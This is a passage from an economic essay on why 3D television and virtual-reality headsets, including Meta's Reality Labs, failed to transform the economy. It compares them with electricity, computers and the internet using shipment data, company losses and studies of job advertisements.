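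It is harder to say how far discomfort reduced viewing at home. In a 2011 phone survey of 1,300 Americans who had seen 3D television, 38% rated it 3 or lower out of 10, twice as many as gave it 8 or more. Yet NPD found that 70% of people who tried a shop demonstration were impressed or amazed. People may enjoy a few minutes of carefully chosen footage more than a whole evening of 3D.

A shortage of 3D programmes probably reduced viewing. At the end of 2010 there were only 40 films and programmes on 3D Blu-ray disc, and the Olympics audience shows that owners responded to attractive programmes. But the audience stayed small even as supply improved. By 2012 the United States had nine 3D channels, and ESPN was making about 140 3D productions a year. Among consumers who weren't interested in a 3D set, the share who blamed a lack of programmes fell from 21% in May 2011 to 14% the following March.

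Weak demand partly caused the shortage. Filming in 3D takes two cameras for every position, a special rig to align them and up to twice the staff. Broadcasters could seldom charge viewers extra for 3D, and without audience figures they had little to offer advertisers. ESPN had to rerun some of its 3D advertisements on its ordinary channels to reach a measurable audience.

At Nakashima's prices, a family that bought a 3D television, a 3D disc player and two extra pairs of shutter glasses would spend about $420 more than the price of a basic set, including the $200 premium for the television. Films cost another $27 each. The high premium of 2010 helps explain the slow start, and shipments rose as the premium fell. But the premium can't explain why people who already owned a set and glasses left them unused.

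The falling premium better explains why makers lost interest. They had wanted a feature that would raise prices, but within two years 3D was routine on expensive sets. Ultra-high-definition screens, with four times as many pixels, then gave them something new to charge for, and viewers needed no glasses to see the sharper picture. ETNews' *Samsung and LG Greatly Reduce Their 3D TV Businesses* reported in early 2016 that Samsung had ordered no new 3D glasses and that LG would cut the share of its televisions with 3D from 40% to 20%. The journalist Chris Forrester reported in *Sky drops 3D channel* (2015) that Sky expected the closure to free satellite capacity for ultra-high-definition broadcasts.

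### A weak counterexample

Few people expected 3D television to change the economy. In its *Case study* of the product, the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics classes it as an incremental innovation that failed for lack of demand. Even the makers' boldest comparison was with colour television, which gave people a better picture but left the productivity of farms, factories and offices about the same.

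3D television would not have been transformative even if it had sold as well as forecasters expected. In 2010 iSuppli predicted sales of $64.4 billion in 2015, less than 0.1% of world output, and people would have spent most of that money on ordinary televisions anyway. Architects, surgeons and teachers might have found uses for 3D screens, but the case for buying one rested on films and sport.

3D television belongs in a reference class of all products with very fast early sales, but not in one limited to technologies that informed people thought might change many industries. It never had a realistic chance of being transformative, so a sceptic who gives it the same weight as nuclear power makes transformation look rarer than the evidence warrants. Virtual-reality headsets are a fairer test because their supporters expected them to change how people work, and because buyers had to choose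 the headset itself.

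## Virtual-reality headsets and Meta's Reality Labs

A virtual-reality (VR) headset shows each eye a slightly different picture, as a 3D television does, and tracks the wearer's head. When the wearer looks left, a computer redraws the scene from the new angle so quickly that the wearer seems to be standing inside it. Supporters expected people to meet, train and work in such scenes as well as play games. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, invested heavily in this idea and changed its name from Facebook in October 2021 to emphasise the "metaverse", a network of shared virtual places. Its Reality Labs division makes its headsets and smart glasses.

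### Shipments and forecasts

Headset shipments have peaked twice. In 2016, most of the headsets shipped were Gear VRs, a cheap Samsung holder that used the owner's phone as its screen. D'Angelo (2017), in *SuperData*, reports that Samsung shipped 4.5 million of that year's 6.3 million VR headsets. According to Fortune (2017), Samsung later gave a free Gear VR to people who pre-ordered a new phone, so shipments, like those of 3D televisions, included some units that people had not chosen to buy.

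The second peak came in 2021 with Meta's Quest 2, a fairly cheap headset that needed no phone or computer. Meta shipped 8.7 million that year, according to Android Central's *Almost 80% of VR headsets sold in 2021 were an Oculus Quest*.

The table compares shipments, in millions, with earlier forecasts by the research firm IDC. The figures come from IDC (2017), IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021*, IDC (2022), IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023), IDC (2024), IDC (2025) and Circuits Assembly's *Growth Expected to Pause for AR/VR Headsets, According to IDC* (2025). Those marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes that IDC published. The 2026 figure is a forecast by another research firm, Omdia, in Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments to fall 12 percent in 2026*.

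| Year | Shipments | Earlier IDC forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10.1 | – | – |
| 2021 | 11.2 | 99.4 | March 2017 |
| 2022 | 8.8 | about 16.5 | March 2022 |
| 2023 | about 6.7 | about 12.8 | December 2022 |
| 2024 | about 7.4 | 9.7 | March 2024 |
| 2026 | 6.2 (Omdia's forecast) | over 50 | March 2022 |
| 2026 | 6.2 (Omdia's forecast) | 35.1 | December 2022 |
| 2026 | 6.2 (Omdia's forecast) | about 12 | March 2025 |

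All of these IDC forecasts were too high, including the one for 2021, a record year. (Early forecasts for 3D television, by contrast, were too low.) IDC partly blamed the decline in 2022 on the end of the pandemic, which had kept people at home with money to spend on entertainment.

Omdia has also postponed the recovery it expected. Its report *VR industry braces for setback* (Jijiashvili, 2023) predicted a resurgence from 2026, but in June 2026 Omdia forecast that shipments of standalone headsets would fall by 15% in 2026 and fall again in 2027, before recovering to just 5 million in 2028.

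Even that may be optimistic. Sellers's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Omdia counted 1.9 million shipments in those six months, including glasses that display a virtual screen. Without the glasses, headset shipments fell by about half, from 2.8 million to 1.4 million. Shipments clearly fell, but the size of the decline is uncertain because other firms found smaller ones. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports a fall of 17% in the first quarter and 18% in the second, and the market shares in IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) imply a fall of about 23% in the second quarter.

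Forecasts for the metaverse were far larger because they covered much more than headsets. In March 2022 the bank Citi estimated that the market could reach $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, and in June the consultancy McKinsey suggested up to $5 trillion. World output was then about $100 trillion. Citi assumed that many people would visit the metaverse on their phones, and McKinsey's largest item was online shopping, so weak headset sales don't directly refute either forecast. But both forecasts are hard to test if ordinary shopping and gaming can count as the metaverse.

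IDC's analysts were more sceptical, writing in March 2022 that talk of the metaverse was driving hype and investment but probably wouldn't affect headset shipments any time soon. They still expected shipments to more than quadruple by 2026.

### Apple's Vision Pro

Apple's Vision Pro, which went on sale in February 2024 for $3,499, tested whether a much better headset would attract new buyers. IDC estimated that Apple shipped 5.2% of that year's headsets, or about 385,000. At full price, they would have brought in about $1.3 billion, equal to around 60% of Reality Labs' revenue for the year.

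That is respectable for one expensive product, but interest faded. Omdia's *Reality check for VR* reported little interest from developers ten months after launch. Counterpoint Research (2025) found that shipments fell in the last quarter of 2024, although sales to businesses rose. By the second quarter of 2026, Apple had only 2.6% of the market for mixed-reality headsets, which use cameras to show wearers their surroundings. The high price explains some of this, but sales of the much cheaper Quest were also falling.

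### Reality Labs' accounts

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from Meta (2026), and those for the first half of 2026 come from a later results announcement, Meta (2026). The third-quarter figures come from *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), and the earlier figures are from Meta's annual reports.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue | Cumulative loss |
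|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.50 | 4.50 | $9.00 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 1.14 | 6.62 | $5.80 | 11.1 |
| 2021 | 2.27 | 10.19 | $4.50 | 21.3 |
| 2022 | 2.16 | 13.72 | $6.40 | 35.0 |
| 2023 | 1.90 | 16.12 | $8.50 | 51.2 |
| 2024 | 2.15 | 17.73 | $8.30 | 68.9 |
| 2025 | 2.21 | 19.19 | $8.70 | 88.1 |
| January to September 2026 | 1.28 | 12.78 | $10.00 | 100.9 |

In the third quarter of 2026, Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, or $9.32 for every dollar of revenue. Hortonworks, the Hadoop company, lost about $1.41 per dollar. Reality Labs' ratio for all of 2026 may be a little better than its ratio for the first nine months, because it earns a large share of its revenue during the holiday season.

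Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, which would bring its total losses since 2019 to about $107 billion. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) gives a lower running total of nearly $88 billion by June, probably because its count starts in late 2020.

### A boom in investment

Reality Labs' sales more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2021. They have been flat since then, while growing investment has almost doubled the division's annual loss.

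An operating loss is only a rough measure of investment. If a company spends $10 billion on a factory that will last twenty years, it typically deducts $500 million a year from its profits. If it spends $10 billion on researchers, it usually deducts most of the money immediately, even if their work leads to a product ten years later. Much of Reality Labs' loss is probably research spending. Some of it comes from selling headsets cheaply, which IDC (2024) called the "ongoing subsidization of hardware". Meta's results do not show how much of the loss comes from each, or how it divides between headsets and glasses.

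Because of the subsidy, Quest shipments overstate how many people would have paid the full cost, much as orders for turnkey reactors did. Ubrani and Llamas (2026) report that Quest shipments had already fallen 42% in 2025, before Meta raised its headset prices in April 2026 to cover more expensive memory chips. Meta's shipments in the quarter after the price rise were 22% lower than a year earlier, but the earlier fall means that the price rise can't be the main reason for the decline.

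Reality Labs lost about $19 billion in 2025, which an independent company would have had to raise from investors or lenders. MapR, a Hadoop company, was close to shutting down after a single lender pulled out. Reality Labs could rely on Meta's apps, which made an operating profit of $102.5 billion that year, mainly from advertising. Its loss equaled 19% of that profit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so other investors cannot force him to stop the spending.

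Customers therefore had little influence over whether the spending continued. If Reality Labs had sold nothing in 2025 and its costs had stayed the same, it would have lost $21.4 billion instead of $19.2 billion, which Meta could still have easily afforded. Ten years of heavy spending by such a company shows that its managers believe in a technology, but is much weaker evidence that anyone else wants it.

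### How much people use headsets

The most direct evidence on retention comes from internal Meta documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2022. They showed that more than half of Quest headsets were no longer in use six months after purchase.

The same documents covered Horizon Worlds, Meta's main attempt at a metaverse, in which people meet as cartoon-like characters and build places for others to visit. Meta had aimed for 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022 and later lowered the target to 280,000, but Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 that October. Most visitors did not return after their first month, and only 9% of the places that users built ever attracted at least 50 visitors. At the time, Horizon Worlds was less than a year old in most countries, and Meta had not yet opened it to phones. But Facebook had about two billion daily users, so Meta was unusually well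 placed to find people who wanted to try it.

Omdia's figures also suggest that many owners stopped using their headsets. *Reality check for VR* (Jijiashvili, 2024) puts sales at 10.1 million headsets in 2022, 7.7 million in 2023 and 6.9 million in 2024, a total of 24.7 million. But only 21.9 million headsets of any age were in active use in 2024. On these figures, more than a tenth of the headsets sold in those three years were out of use, and the share was higher if any older headsets were still in use. Some owners had bought a replacement, but Omdia found that few Quest 2 owners were upgrading.

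There is little recent public evidence on how long people spend in VR. In 2016 the average session lasted seven minutes on a phone-based headset and twelve minutes on an expensive one. Later headsets are more comfortable and have better games, so sessions may well be longer now.

Small audiences also limit what developers can earn. ICTbusiness reports Omdia's estimate that people spent $904 million on VR content in 2024, or about $41 per active headset. If app stores kept 30%, developers worldwide shared about $630 million. Reality Labs' costs that year were about $380 million a week. Omdia expected content spending to reach $1.3 billion by 2029, growth of less than 8% a year.

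This is a bad sign for VR as a general-purpose technology, which would need other companies to keep inventing new uses for it. Symbolics had a similar problem with its Lisp machines. Meta has tried to get around the problem by paying for much of VR's development itself, but one company is unlikely to think of all the ways that hospitals, factories and schools might use a headset.

Businesses are the most promising customers. Counterpoint Research reports that demand from companies and governments has held up better than consumer demand, partly because these buyers are less sensitive to price. For example, an engineer can walk around a virtual copy of a factory before anyone builds the real one. Robot makers, especially in China, use headsets to control robots remotely and to record movements for training them. If such robots became common, VR would have helped in a small way to transform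 manufacturing. But in 2017 IDC expected businesses to buy 38 million headsets in 2021, and makers shipped less than a third of that number to all customers that year.

So far, VR has become a limited industry that mainly serves gamers. It has not met the expectation that large numbers of people would use headsets for work and everyday communication. That could still change, since modern consumer headsets are only about ten years old.

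### The move towards AI

Meta is now spending much more on AI. Its capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025, and by October it expected $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) links the increase to AI. Meta also laid off about 8,000 people across the company in May 2026, at a cost of $1.18 billion in severance. These company-wide cuts don't by themselves show that Meta is retreating from VR.

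Zuckerberg's plans are clearer evidence. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta would invest in VR more slowly and prioritize "personal superintelligence", its name for a very capable AI assistant. Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs". The timing suggests that competition for Meta's money slowed the spending more than weak demand did. Headset sales had peaked five years earlier, but in the third quarter of 2026 Meta spent $2.1 billion more cash than its business brought in.

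Meta's next headset, the Meta VR Glasses, will go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. They weigh about 100 grams, roughly a fifth as much as a Quest 3, because the processor is in a separate unit connected by a cable. Meta is promoting them for films, live sport and office work. The lower weight removes one common complaint about headsets, but the price makes them an unlikely replacement for the Quest as a cheap games machine, and Meta has not announced another Quest.

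### Are smart glasses the same technology?

Sales of smart glasses are growing as headset sales fall. Omdia estimates that 8.7 million AI glasses shipped in 2025, about four times as many as the year before (Cyprus Mail, *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market*, 2026). Meta shipped 7.4 million of them, mostly under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Growth may be slowing. Ubrani's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) reports growth of 167% in the first quarter of 2026, while TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) reports 35% in the second quarter and a first decline in China.

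Whether these sales belong to VR depends on the product:

| Product | What the wearer gets | Same technology as VR? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta VR Glasses | A virtual scene around the wearer | Yes |
| Display glasses, such as RayNeo's | A large virtual screen for films and games | Partly |
| AI glasses, such as most Ray-Ban Metas | A camera, speakers and a voice assistant | No |

Most AI glasses have no display and compete with headphones and phone cameras, so someone who wears them to take photographs hasn't adopted even a simple form of VR. Combining their shipments with those of headsets can be very misleading. Llamas and Ubrani (2025) forecast that combined shipments of headsets and glasses would grow 42% in 2025, but Quest shipments fell 42% that year.

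Display glasses are better evidence for absorption, because people use them for some of the same films and games as headsets. Omdia's analyst Qiran Ju says buyers are giving up some immersion for lighter, more convenient devices. But the glasses have so far replaced only a small part of the lost headset sales. On Omdia's figures, shipments of the glasses rose by about 170,000 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while headset shipments fell by about 1.4 million.

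AI glasses have not raised Reality Labs' revenue much either. At $300 each, 7.4 million pairs would cost shoppers $2.2 billion, as much as the division's entire revenue in 2025. Since Reality Labs also sold headsets, Meta must have received well under $300 a pair, probably because it shares the proceeds with shops and its partner, the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. In the third quarter of 2026, growth in glasses revenue only partly offset lower Quest sales, and the division's total revenue fell 6%.

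### Meta's case for the spending

IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg sees VR as a necessary step towards a more important product, everyday glasses that will one day mix holograms with the real world. Meta expects Reality Labs' loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027, and expects the division to move towards profit after that as AI makes its glasses more useful.

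The technical part of this is plausible, because a company that learns to make small displays and track head movements for headsets can use the same skills in glasses. The smaller loss in 2027 is weaker evidence, because Meta can achieve it by cutting costs. To cover $15 billion through sales of the new VR Glasses alone, the division would need to sell about 11.5 million pairs, even if they cost nothing to make. That is more than the total number of headsets all makers shipped in 2021.

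Meta could also own the system on which its apps run if glasses replaced phones, which gives it a reason to invest beyond selling devices. People mostly use its apps on phones running Apple's or Google's software, and Meta warns investors about its dependence on "mobile operating systems, networks, and standards that we do not control".

Even if Meta expected the technology to fail, a small chance of such a large payoff could justify the losses. Suppose success would bring Meta an extra $100 billion a year indefinitely, roughly what its apps earned in 2025. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that income would be worth about $1 trillion today. A one-in-ten chance of it would therefore be worth $100 billion, about what Reality Labs has lost since 2019. If the income were ten years away, the chance would have to be about one in four to justify the same losses.

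## What separates these booms from those that changed the economy

A feature of failed booms is useful as a warning only if successful booms mostly lacked it. Heavy losses by backers do not meet that standard. Meta's advertising profits have paid for headsets that relatively few people use, but electricity, computers and the internet also had backers who lost fortunes.

### The six technologies compared

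| | US nuclear power | Expert systems and Lisp machines | Hadoop | Cryptocurrency exchanges and mining | 3D television | Virtual-reality headsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid, and with what money | Utilities, with borrowed money and customers' bills; manufacturers covered early losses | Companies, defence agencies and research laboratories | Companies; investors covered the vendors' losses | Traders and miners, hoping for higher coin prices | Households that mostly wanted a better television | Households; Meta's advertising profits covered most of the cost |
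| Repeat use | Constant | About a third of catalogued systems still thriving after five years | Regular at some companies; others wrote their systems off | Frequent trading, few payments | Low | More than half of Quests out of use after six months |
| Industries served | One, electricity supply | Several, with few large systems in each | Many, but mainly companies with a lot of data | Mainly finance | Home entertainment | Mainly games |
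| Unit cost as output grew | Rose | Fell for machines, but not for writing rules | Software was free; skilled staff were scarce | Mining got harder by design | Fell quickly | Unclear, because Meta sold below cost |
| Inventions by users | Few | Some, but hard to reuse elsewhere | Many at data-rich companies | Mostly new things to trade | Few | Some, in training and robotics |
| Cheaper substitute | Coal | Ordinary workstations and software | Rented cloud services | Cards and bank transfers | Watching in 2D | Phones, consoles and televisions |
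| How the boom ended | Orders collapsed when demand forecasts fell | Lisp machine makers failed and software products faded | Cloud services absorbed its function | Revenue fell with coin prices, then recovered | Makers dropped the feature | Shipments fell after 2021 and Meta slowed its spending |

The technologies in the table do not all share a single weakness. Reactors did the best of any on repeat use and the worst on cost. Hadoop did best on the number of industries and on inventions by users, and the function it served grew more after the product declined than in any other case.

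### How large the booms were

The six booms differed widely in size. According to the Energy Information Administration, utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973. If each had a capacity of 1,100 megawatts and utilities expected to pay $400 per kilowatt, about three times Oyster Creek's price per kilowatt, the orders would have been worth about $18 billion, or about 1.3% of that year's US GDP of roughly $1.43 trillion.

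In 2021, bitcoin miners earned about $16.4 billion, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had revenue of $7.8 billion. Together they took in about $24 billion, or 0.025% of world output of roughly $97 trillion. Including other exchanges and coins would raise the total, but even three times as much would be less than 0.1% of world output.

The same calculation for the other booms gives these shares:

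| Boom | Peak amount | Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | $18 billion of orders | 1973 | 1.3% (US) |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | $430 million of revenue, on a generous count | Late 1980s | 0.008% (US) |
| Hadoop | $800 million of customer spending | 2017 | 0.001% (world) |
| Coinbase and bitcoin mining | $24 billion of revenue | 2021 | 0.025% (world) |
| 3D television | $37 billion of sales, including $8 billion extra for 3D | 2012 | 0.05% (world); 0.01% for the extra |
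| Virtual reality, Reality Labs sales | $2.3 billion of revenue | 2021 | 0.002% (world) |
| Virtual reality, Reality Labs spending | $21.4 billion of costs | 2025 | 0.02% (world) |

The nuclear figure is a commitment to spend over many years, while the others are for a single year. Spread over eight years, the 1973 orders come to about 0.16% of GDP a year, which is still the largest share in the table.

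Early revenue was a poor guide to which technologies would change the economy. Netscape, whose browser introduced millions of people to the web, had revenue of about $346 million in 1996. That was about 0.001% of world output, the same share as Hadoop two decades later. American power stations took in roughly 0.35% of GDP in 1902, but that was twenty years after Edison opened his first New York station. IBM's worldwide revenue equalled about 0.7% of US GDP in 1969, some eighteen years after the first commercial computers. The successful technologies were small industries in their first few years and grew large because people kept finding uses for them.

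### Warning signs that the successes shared

Investors paid for much of the early growth of electricity and the internet. Samuel Insull's group of electric utilities, which was built on layers of debt, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small shareholders, but its power stations kept running. Amazon opened in 1995 and did not make an annual profit until 2003. Computers depended more on the government. The Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, in 1951, and the armed forces were among the largest early customers. Lisp machines also relied on defence money, so that reliance can't explain why they failed.

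Vendor losses also fail to distinguish the two groups. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, written around 2019 for Issues in Science and Technology, reported that the share of American start-ups that were profitable when they went public had fallen to its lowest level since the dot-com bubble. It cited this as evidence of hype, and placed AI, smartphones, blockchain and driverless vehicles in the same speculative bubble. But the dot-com companies had lost money on the internet, which did transform the economy. Tesla, one of the loss-making companies in the article, has reported a profit every year since 2020. General Electric and RCA left the computer industry around 1970 after years of losses, while computers continued to spread.

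Who pays still matters, because subsidised sales, like those of turnkey reactors and Quest headsets, are weaker evidence of demand. But knowing that sales were subsidised helps much less in predicting what customers might eventually do with the technology.

A cheaper substitute looks like a more serious problem, but nearly every technology has a rival for some of its uses. Some economists define a general-purpose technology partly by its lack of substitutes. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) reject that test in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*. They point out that electricity, which almost everyone accepts as a general-purpose technology, was competing with gas for the household market in the 1930s.

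A more important difference is whether a rival technology could do the same job. Cave and colleagues suggest that a technology's impact depends on how far it loosens a constraint on the economy. Steam and electricity did this when muscle and water limited the power available to factories. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, produced the same electricity as a coal plant. Substitutes for Lisp machines and Hadoop threatened the vendors, but users could still do the same work.

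### Repeat use and falling cost

Electricity, computers and the internet all had repeat customers. Power companies billed by the meter, so their revenue depended on use. IBM rented out most of its early machines, and customers could return any they had no use for. A 3D television or a headset brings in most of its revenue at the sale, so shipments could rise while the products sat unused.

Low repeat use is therefore a good reason to doubt that a product will transform anything, but high repeat use proves little. Refrigerators and reactors both run all day, and Coinbase's customers trade repeatedly but are mostly making the same bet. How often customers use a product matters, but so does whether they find new uses for it.

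Falling cost is closer to a requirement. The average price American households paid for electricity fell by more than half between 1902 and 1930, even though most other prices rose. Computers improved far faster. Issues in Science and Technology describes processing power as doubling every two years for more than half a century. At that rate, processing power grows more than 30 million times in fifty years. Each fall in the price of computing made it worthwhile for somebody to try a use that had been too expensive.

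Nuclear power clearly fails this test because its cost rose, which helps explain why utilities didn't find new uses for cheap electricity. Lisp machines and 3D televisions pass, since both became much cheaper, but a lower price only helps if many people would then do more with the product.

Whether a lower price reflects lower costs also matters. An article in Issues in Science and Technology compares ride-sharing with taxis, which use the same kinds of cars, drivers and roads. A ride-sharing company can lower its fares by losing money, but that doesn't make a journey cheaper to provide. Comparing prices with costs would also have helped a utility in 1965, if General Electric had published its costs.

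### Immediate uses and later inventions

The internet was useful to its users immediately and became more useful later. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a study of 86,879 American business locations in 2000, which found that simple tools such as email and web browsing were somewhat more common outside big cities, where easier communication was worth more. Advanced uses, such as software for managing a whole company's operations, were more common in big cities, where people with the necessary skills were easier to find.

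Businesses had to come up with their own inventions to use the technology in advanced ways. For example, a company that began selling online reached a more varied group of buyers and had to change its range of products to suit them. An insurer that sold through independent agents needed a way to stop those agents from offering a rival's policy to customers who had come through the insurer's website.

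Electricity's early customers used it mainly for street lighting and trams. Household appliances and redesigned factories came later and did most to raise productivity, but electricity was already useful to its first customers without them.

The technologies that changed the economy were useful immediately and also led their users to invent new things. Hadoop and expert-system shells had no immediate use, which made a first sale harder to justify and a repeat sale less likely. 3D televisions and headsets worked out of the box but led to few inventions by their users.

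Some inventions by users also need a stable product to build on. Cave and colleagues describe a risk called "excess volatility", in which new versions of a technology replace each other before the industries that use it can develop anything. Hadoop's customers had a similar problem, because many were still learning to run its dozens of components when Spark and the cloud services arrived.

### Twenty-one technologies in job advertisements

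Six failures and three successes are a small sample, so comparing them can only suggest which features matter. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, compared 21 technologies using the same data for each. They started with technologies from the 1995 to 2019 editions of Gartner's "hype cycle", a regular chart of much-discussed technologies, so their list includes disappointments as well as successes. They kept those that matched skills in a database of about 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019.

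They used four measures, based on the standard definition of a general-purpose technology:

- how evenly advertisements that mention the technology are spread across industries;
- how many of those advertisements are for research jobs;
- what fraction are for research jobs;
- how evenly the research jobs are spread across industries.

The first and last measures use a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the technology is equally common in every industry's advertisements and close to 1 if nearly all the demand comes from one industry. The last measure is the most interesting, because a research job at a bank or hospital is a sign that customers are inventing things for themselves.

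Six of the technologies, including machine learning and big data, often appeared in the same advertisements. Goldfarb and colleagues used machine learning to represent this group, which left 16 technologies to rank. These are some of the rankings for 2019:

| Technology | Spread of all jobs | Number of research jobs | Fraction in research | Spread of research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
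| Cloud computing | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Robotics | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Telecommunications | 1 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Service-oriented architecture | 4 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Blockchain | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Virtual reality | 12 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Nanotechnology | 14 | 12 | 2 | 13 |

Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that machine learning and related technologies were relatively likely to be general-purpose technologies, and that blockchain was unlikely to become one in its current form. Big data, the field that Hadoop served, also scored well. Its research jobs were about as evenly spread as those in robotics and outnumbered those in cloud computing. This fits the view that what Hadoop did was more promising than the companies that sold it.

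The number of industries that want a technology is not enough on its own to identify a general-purpose technology. Demand for service-oriented architecture, a way of building business software from separate parts, was spread slightly more evenly across industries than demand for machine learning. Yet few people think it was a general-purpose technology, and it ranked only twelfth for the spread of research jobs. A high share of research jobs is also misleading, because it favours specialised science. The gene-editing method CRISPR ranked first on that measure, with 71% of its job advertisements in research.

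The most useful comparison is between machine learning and virtual reality, because demand for both grew quickly:

| | Machine learning, 2010 | Machine learning, 2019 | Virtual reality, 2010 | Virtual reality, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 7,255 | 152,002 | 507 | 13,299 |
| Gini coefficient, all jobs | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Gini coefficient, research jobs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

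Job advertisements for virtual reality grew 26-fold and those for machine learning grew 21-fold, but machine learning jobs spread widely across industries while virtual reality jobs stayed in much the same ones. The Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated the jobs are across industries, tends to be high when there are few advertisements. Virtual reality's lack of change is therefore striking, because growth alone should have lowered its coefficient.

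The measure can overstate a technology's potential. 3D printing also spread to more industries over these years, with its coefficient falling from 0.91 to 0.75, but it has had no clear effect on the wider economy so far. Job advertisements show what employers hope to do, and some list a fashionable skill that the job barely needs. Goldfarb and colleagues found that their measures matched older ones based on patents and helped predict the number of patents five years later. But they could not check the rankings against a technology's eventual effect on productivity, and they present the results only as relative likelihoods.

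### How 1,286 technologies spread

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, studied a far larger group. They searched about three million American patents for two-word phrases that were not in common use before 1970, such as "cloud computing". They kept the influential phrases and used Wikipedia to remove those that didn't describe a technology, which left 1,286 technologies. They then looked for these in job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and in companies' earnings calls, where executives answer investors' questions.

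They call a technology "economically impactful" if it came up in more than 100 earnings calls. Only 276 of the 1,286 technologies did, but these accounted for about 77% of the job advertisements that mentioned any of the technologies. Debit cards and online games qualify, as do personal computers and machine learning, so this is a much lower standard than transforming the economy.

Jobs involving a new technology start in a few places and spread slowly. The gap between regions shrinks by about 18% in the first ten years, and at that rate it would take more than fifty years to disappear. The jobs also become less specialised. About 57% require a degree at first, and that share falls by roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year.

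Kalyani and colleagues found that less important technologies spread in much the same way as more important ones. The two groups differed most clearly in where they began. Five urban areas, including San Francisco and New York, produced 25% of the patents for technologies rarely mentioned in earnings calls and 47% of the patents for those mentioned most. Important technologies also tended to be relevant to more industries, which agrees with the job-advertisement rankings.

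An earlier version of the research, *The Diffusion of Disruptive Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), shows why the word "disruptive" calls for caution. It tracked 29 technologies, including virtual reality and 3D printing, that companies had come to discuss at least ten times as often since 2002. Jobs involving 28 of the 29 became more evenly spread across the country over time. The exception was search engines, which have probably changed more people's work than most of the others. The share of those jobs needing a degree fell for both virtual reality and AI.

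Attention to a technology can also drop because it has succeeded. Bloom and colleagues found that talk of touchscreens rose and then faded, presumably because they had become too ordinary to mention. Talk of 3D television faded in a similar way because companies had given up on it.

### The problem of choosing features afterwards

Anyone who knows how these booms turned out can find features that seem to explain the outcomes, but with only nine cases, some features will fit by luck. If a feature is unrelated to success and each technology independently has a 50% chance of having it, there is a 1 in 256 chance that all six failures have it and none of the three successes do, or the reverse. A researcher who tried 50 such features would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one perfect fit.

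Judgement makes this much worse, because somebody has to decide whether Hadoop served "many" industries or whether cryptocurrency led to inventions by its users. If two of the nine cases could reasonably go either way, only seven have to match, and the chance that one feature fits perfectly rises to 1 in 64. A researcher who tried 50 features would then find at least one perfect fit more than half the time.

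The combination of immediate uses and later inventions deserves particular suspicion. It fits all nine cases, but it was drawn from them, and nobody has tested it on others.

The number of industries that use a technology and the inventions its users make are better criteria for separating these booms from transformative ones. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg included both in their definition of general purpose technologies in 1995, before Hadoop, Bitcoin, the 3D television boom and modern headsets existed. These later failures can therefore test the definition, unlike the earlier successes it was based on. Goldfarb and colleagues also applied the same measures to every technology on their list, which left less room to adjust the criteria to suit each case.

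Even so, their method would have missed machine learning in 2010, when only telecommunications stood out. Machine learning became commercially attractive after 2012, when a technique called deep learning did unusually well in an image-recognition competition. Electricity would probably have failed a similar test in 1890. A good result on these measures is therefore more informative than a bad one, especially in the first few years.

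### Which features to look for

The table ranks the features by how well the evidence supports them as signs that a technology will transform an economy, and shows whether an observer could have seen each one during the boom.

| Rank | Feature | Visible early? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventions by users in many industries | Partly, through research jobs | Part of the 1995 definition; separates machine learning from virtual reality and blockchain; missed machine learning in 2010 |
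| 2 | Number of industries served | Partly, through job advertisements | Both large studies support it, but service-oriented architecture also scored well |
| 3 | Falling unit cost | Usually, though not for reactors still under construction | True of electricity and computers; also true of Lisp machines and 3D television |
| 4 | Repeat use | Yes, if sellers publish it or someone surveys owners | Counts against 3D television and headsets, but not nuclear power |
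| 5 | No cheaper substitute | Yes | Electricity had a rival in gas; more useful for judging vendors |
| 6 | Customers paying from their own budgets | Sometimes; the turnkey losses were mostly hidden | Investors and governments also paid for the successes |
| 7 | Large share of GDP | Yes | Nuclear orders were large and Netscape's revenue was tiny |
| 8 | No crash at the end | No | Internet shares crashed too |

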